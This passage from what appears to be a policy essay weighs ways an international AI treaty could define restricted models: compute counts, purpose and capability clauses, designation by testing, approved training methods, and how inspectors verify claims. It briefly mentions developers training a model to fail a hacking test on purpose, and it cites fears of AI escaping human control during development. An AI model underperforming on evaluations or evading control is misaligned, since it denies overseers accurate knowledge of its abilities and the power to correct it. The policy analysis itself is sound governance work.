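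The American process is less open. Executive Order 14409, the June 2026 order that set up voluntary checks of new models, requires officials to develop a secret set of tests for the hacking abilities of AI models and decide how well a model must do to count as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence service, makes the determination, according to the text in the Federal Register (2026). The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* confirms that this status depends on a model's cyber capabilities. Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* notes that the order does not define the term.

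IAPS, a think tank, noted that the order also didn't specify which factors would count or how much the public would learn. Officials finished the testing framework in August without publishing it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. On 13 October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders still didn't know which models the framework covers. Conner called the system "de facto" licensing, although the order describes it as voluntary.

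Officials have a reasonable case for keeping some of this secret. If they publish a hacking test, developers can train a model to fail it on purpose, and attackers may learn what to try. But a developer can't use a secret test to decide whether to start a training run. An American judge called this problem "secret law" in the case about rifle scopes, and the order on Anthropic's models showed how suddenly an unpublished standard can take effect. The draft clause therefore requires published reasons. The technical body could describe the abilities it found and the level that counts while keeping the exact questions secret.

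Designation has a second weakness if the aim is to control development. Officials need a model to test, so by the time they act, the developer has already built what the treaty reserved for the consortium. Scher and colleagues would reduce this delay for training runs of 10²² operations or more by letting the technical body request copies of the model during training and order a pause if it sees worrying abilities. A consortium could do the same, but only for runs that developers declare or inspectors find.

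### Approving methods in advance

The methods clause comes almost directly from the superintelligence draft. Scher and colleagues propose that the technical body keep a list of permitted techniques, and that American and Chinese inspectors check the training code against it before a monitored run begins. Unlike an ordinary control list, a list of approved methods requires prior permission for anything new, including a new way to avoid the compute limit.

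That is an advantage, but methods are only loosely related to results. Engineers could use the same architecture and training algorithm for a weather model and a hacking model. The draft's definition of methods also leaves out prompting and anything else that doesn't change a model's parameters, so the list wouldn't limit extra computing when a model is used. And every honest researcher with a better algorithm would have to wait for approval. Scher and colleagues accept this delay because they want to stop general AI progress. It would be harder to justify in a treaty that only reserved the largest models for a consortium and left everyone else free to improve small ones.

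### Three cases

The three cases below are invented, and so are their figures.

In the first case, a company wants to train a model that takes 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations. It does half the training in one country, then passes the unfinished model to a sister company abroad, which does the other half. Each run uses 8 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the limit.

In the second, a start-up collects answers from a frontier model that took 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train. It uses them to train a small model with 2 × 10²³ operations, a fiftieth of the limit. The small model turns out to be nearly as good at hacking as the large one.

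In the third case, a group of national weather services trains a forecasting model with 2 × 10²⁵ operations. The model turns atmospheric measurements into maps of wind, rain and temperature, but it can't write text or code.

| Rule | Split training run | Small distilled model | Large weather model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number alone | Missed, if each run counts separately | Missed | Caught |
| Purpose clause | Caught, if files show the aim | Caught, if files show the aim | Released |
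| Capability clause | Caught, if the design targets match the annex | Missed, if the hacking ability was a by-product | Released |
| Splitting clause | Caught, if the limit was the reason | Missed | Still caught |
| Designation clause | Caught, after tests | Caught, if somebody finds and tests it | Released, if the authority agrees |
| Methods clause | Missed, if both runs use approved methods | Caught, if the list leaves out distillation | Still caught |

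A treaty needs a splitting clause to catch the split run only if its numerical rule is badly written. The rule could count every operation that contributed to the final parameters, regardless of who performed it or where. The two halves would then add up to 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations, and nobody would have to ask why the company had divided them. The splitting clause is still useful for arrangements that the drafters of a counting rule did not foresee, such as two companies training separate models and merging them. But a developer with a plausible excuse, such as a power shortage at the first data centre, might escape the splitting clause, though it would still fall under a counting rule.

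The same method works badly for distillation. If the treaty adds the large model's training to the small model's total, the start-up's model easily exceeds the limit. But the internet contains a lot of text from frontier models, so an honest developer who trains on web pages would also have to count the same 3 × 10²⁵ operations. The treaty would need to set a minimum amount of copied material, and someone would have to measure how much each developer had used.

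The start-up's purpose is also unclear. It may have wanted to match the best model at hacking, or it may have wanted a cheap programming assistant and been surprised by the result. In the second case, the purpose clause would let it go on selling the model, which is just as dangerous either way. Designation works better here because the authority looks at the model instead of the developer. Gupta and Reddie make a similar argument about AI weapons. Their definition covers an "objective immediate capability" to cause harm, whatever the developer says, because they consider intent hard to prove and too weak a basis for prevention.

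But the authority has to know that the model exists. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, 160 H100s could finish the start-up's training in about two weeks. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably find data centres of about 10,000 H100s or more, which need 10 megawatts of power and conspicuous cooling equipment. A site with 100 chips fits in an ordinary-looking 12-metre container, so inspectors would have to rely on sales records, informants or the frontier model's owner noticing a strange number of questions. No wording can fix this problem, which also affects a numerical threshold, since 1,000 H100s would reach 10²⁵ operations in about four months from a building that could pass for an ordinary office.

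The weather model is the easiest case, and it suggests that purpose wording works better for releasing models than for catching them. The weather services want officials to know what their model is for, so they will hand over the design papers, the data and the model itself. A company secretly trying to match the consortium has good reason to write less down. The American rules on aircraft parts fit this pattern, since an exporter who wants a release has to supply the documents. False claims are still possible, but it would be hard to pass off a language model as a weather model to an inspector who can see the training data.

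Mixed cases are harder. Suppose the weather services add a language model so that farmers can ask questions about the forecast. Training it separately with 10²³ operations wouldn't change much. But if they train one combined model with 2 × 10²⁵ operations, "forecasting" no longer fully describes its purpose, and an official would have to decide how much general ability is too much. The capability clause would at least give that official specific levels to test.

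### Is there a use to control?

Catch-all controls rely on distinguishing an item from its use, as with the pump and the nerve agent plant. A general-purpose model doesn't fit this pattern well. Its developer may have no single use in mind, and there may be no useful answer to what it is "specially designed" for.

The danger may also come from the model itself. Scher and colleagues define superintelligence as AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. They worry most about systems that stop being passive tools and could do harm without a malicious user. If they are right, asking about the end user misses the main danger. They do not direct this argument at catch-all controls, but it is a serious objection to borrowing language from those controls.

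One reply is to treat the training run as the end use. The items would be chips, electricity and data, which all have many harmless uses, and the prohibited use would be training a model that the treaty reserves for the consortium. The American rule on chips for Chinese supercomputers already works this way, although a supercomputer is not itself a weapon. This reply is an inference from that rule. It would give chip sellers something to look for, but the treaty would still have to define the forbidden model.

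Generality can also be a design purpose. New York's wording shows that legislators think courts can recognise it, and a developer's choice of data and tests would be evidence. A developer who wants a general model gathers text on every subject and tests the model on law, medicine and programming, while a developer of weather models does neither. The phrase "designed to be general" would therefore exclude weather models, but it would cover thousands of small chatbots as well as frontier models, so a treaty would have to combine it with a level of ability or a number of operations.

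Gupta and Reddie would respond to the objection very differently, because they think governments should control harmful uses and demonstrated abilities instead of the scale of training. They draw on the law of armed conflict, under which states must review new weapons for their effects and expected use as well as their physical form. A computer virus can be a weapon in this sense. They also think compute limits favour rich companies and countries, which can afford both the chips and the lawyers. They think advancing the frontier should be encouraged, so they would presumably oppose a consortium with a monopoly on it.

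Their definition has a sensible limit for research. The harm must be immediate or achievable with few resources, so a crop-monitoring model that would need substantial retraining to find military targets doesn't count as a weapon.

The case for use-based controls is strongest for harms that a person has to choose to cause. A company that runs a model on its own servers can check who its customers are, refuse dangerous requests and report suspicious ones. It can do little once people have downloaded the model, and it is unclear how much such monitoring catches even on the company's own servers. If the danger is that a model escapes human control during development, use-based controls start too late, because they apply only when somebody has a finished model to use. So the choice between use-based controls and limits on training depends largely on whether a government worries more about hackers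 and terrorists, whom controls on use could do much to stop, or about the loss of control that Scher and colleagues fear.

Gupta and Reddie would keep compute thresholds, but they want officials to test continuously for dangerous abilities and adjust the thresholds when the results change. If tests show that a dangerous system now runs on cheaper chips, the chip thresholds should change too. They say American policy has been unstable because it lacks such a standard. Within a year of publishing the AI Diffusion Rule, the government had dropped it and approved sales of powerful chips to selected Chinese customers for a share of the revenue. Nobody had defined the harm precisely, so no evidence could show whether relaxing the rules was safe.

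This suggests that a treaty could use purpose language more modestly, to state the danger and require the technical body to revise the number with that danger in mind. Developers would apply the number, and only the officials who revise it would have to interpret the purpose. The Chemical Weapons Convention's guidelines for adding substances to its lists refer back to the treaty's definition in much the same way. A number with a stated reason is also harder to give up in a negotiation about something else.

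### Who would judge intent?

The purpose clause would give a consortium a conflict of interest, because the consortium would decide whether other developers want to match its own best model and would keep its monopoly whenever it decided that they did. An American-led consortium of the kind Belfield describes could rule against a Chinese company without any Chinese official having a vote. Its reasoning might be sound, but the Chinese government would have little reason to believe so.

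The usual remedy is to keep the assessor separate from the competitors. The IAEA, for example, is a more credible inspector because it doesn't sell reactors. Gupta and Reddie want the testing body to be independent of the companies it assesses, to include independent researchers and civil society groups, and to publish how it builds its tests, with narrow exceptions for security. For a consortium, that would mean having one organisation train models and another inspect, test and designate.

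Separation doesn't settle who controls the inspectors. In the superintelligence draft, the United States and China are the first members of an Executive Council, and each can veto the technical body's decisions. The body's director can change the compute limits immediately if waiting would be dangerous, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it. If designation worked the same way, a government with a veto could end the designation of its own company's model after thirty days by voting against it.

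Monitored training runs, by contrast, require written approval under the draft from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site, so a run doesn't happen if they disagree about a developer's intentions. This is safer against a secret superintelligence project, but it also lets each country delay the other's drug research by claiming to have doubts. A numerical limit prevents most such disputes. Scher and colleagues note that treaties often use numerical caps to avoid arguments over qualitative language, citing the 1974 agreement that limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons.

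Rivals can do a lot to verify each other's measurements. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe AI chips with a built-in processor that checks whether the chips' owners follow agreed rules. If two blocs don't trust a common design, each could supply its own processor, and the device would lock whenever the two gave different results. Inspectors could also take finished devices apart. If they examined one in every thousand, they would have about a 63% chance of finding at least one tampered device in a batch that contained a thousand of them.

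There is no good equivalent for intent. Processors with the same specification should give the same result, so a mismatch is a sign of a fault or tampering. If two governments each appointed a panel to read the same company emails, and the treaty required both panels to agree, a mismatch might only mean that honest people had read an ambiguous email differently. The treaty would still need a rule for which panel prevails.

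Getting access to the emails is also difficult, because inspectors can seldom count on the access that the Security Council gave them in Iraq. Scher and colleagues propose interviews with researchers and permanent American and Chinese auditors inside high-risk organisations. Officials from the researcher's own government could sit in to prevent misconduct, which might reassure the researcher or discourage honest answers. Companies would also reasonably worry about showing trade secrets to a rival's auditors.

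A numerical definition would still require trust. Ansari reports estimates that tamper-resistant counters on AI chips would take between 18 months and four years to develop, and about four more years to spread widely enough. Until then, inspectors would depend heavily on what developers declare. They could compare the declarations with power use and chip sales, but a company could falsify its logs to hide half of a training run. To prove the falsification, inspectors would need many of the same files and witnesses as they would to prove the company's intent.
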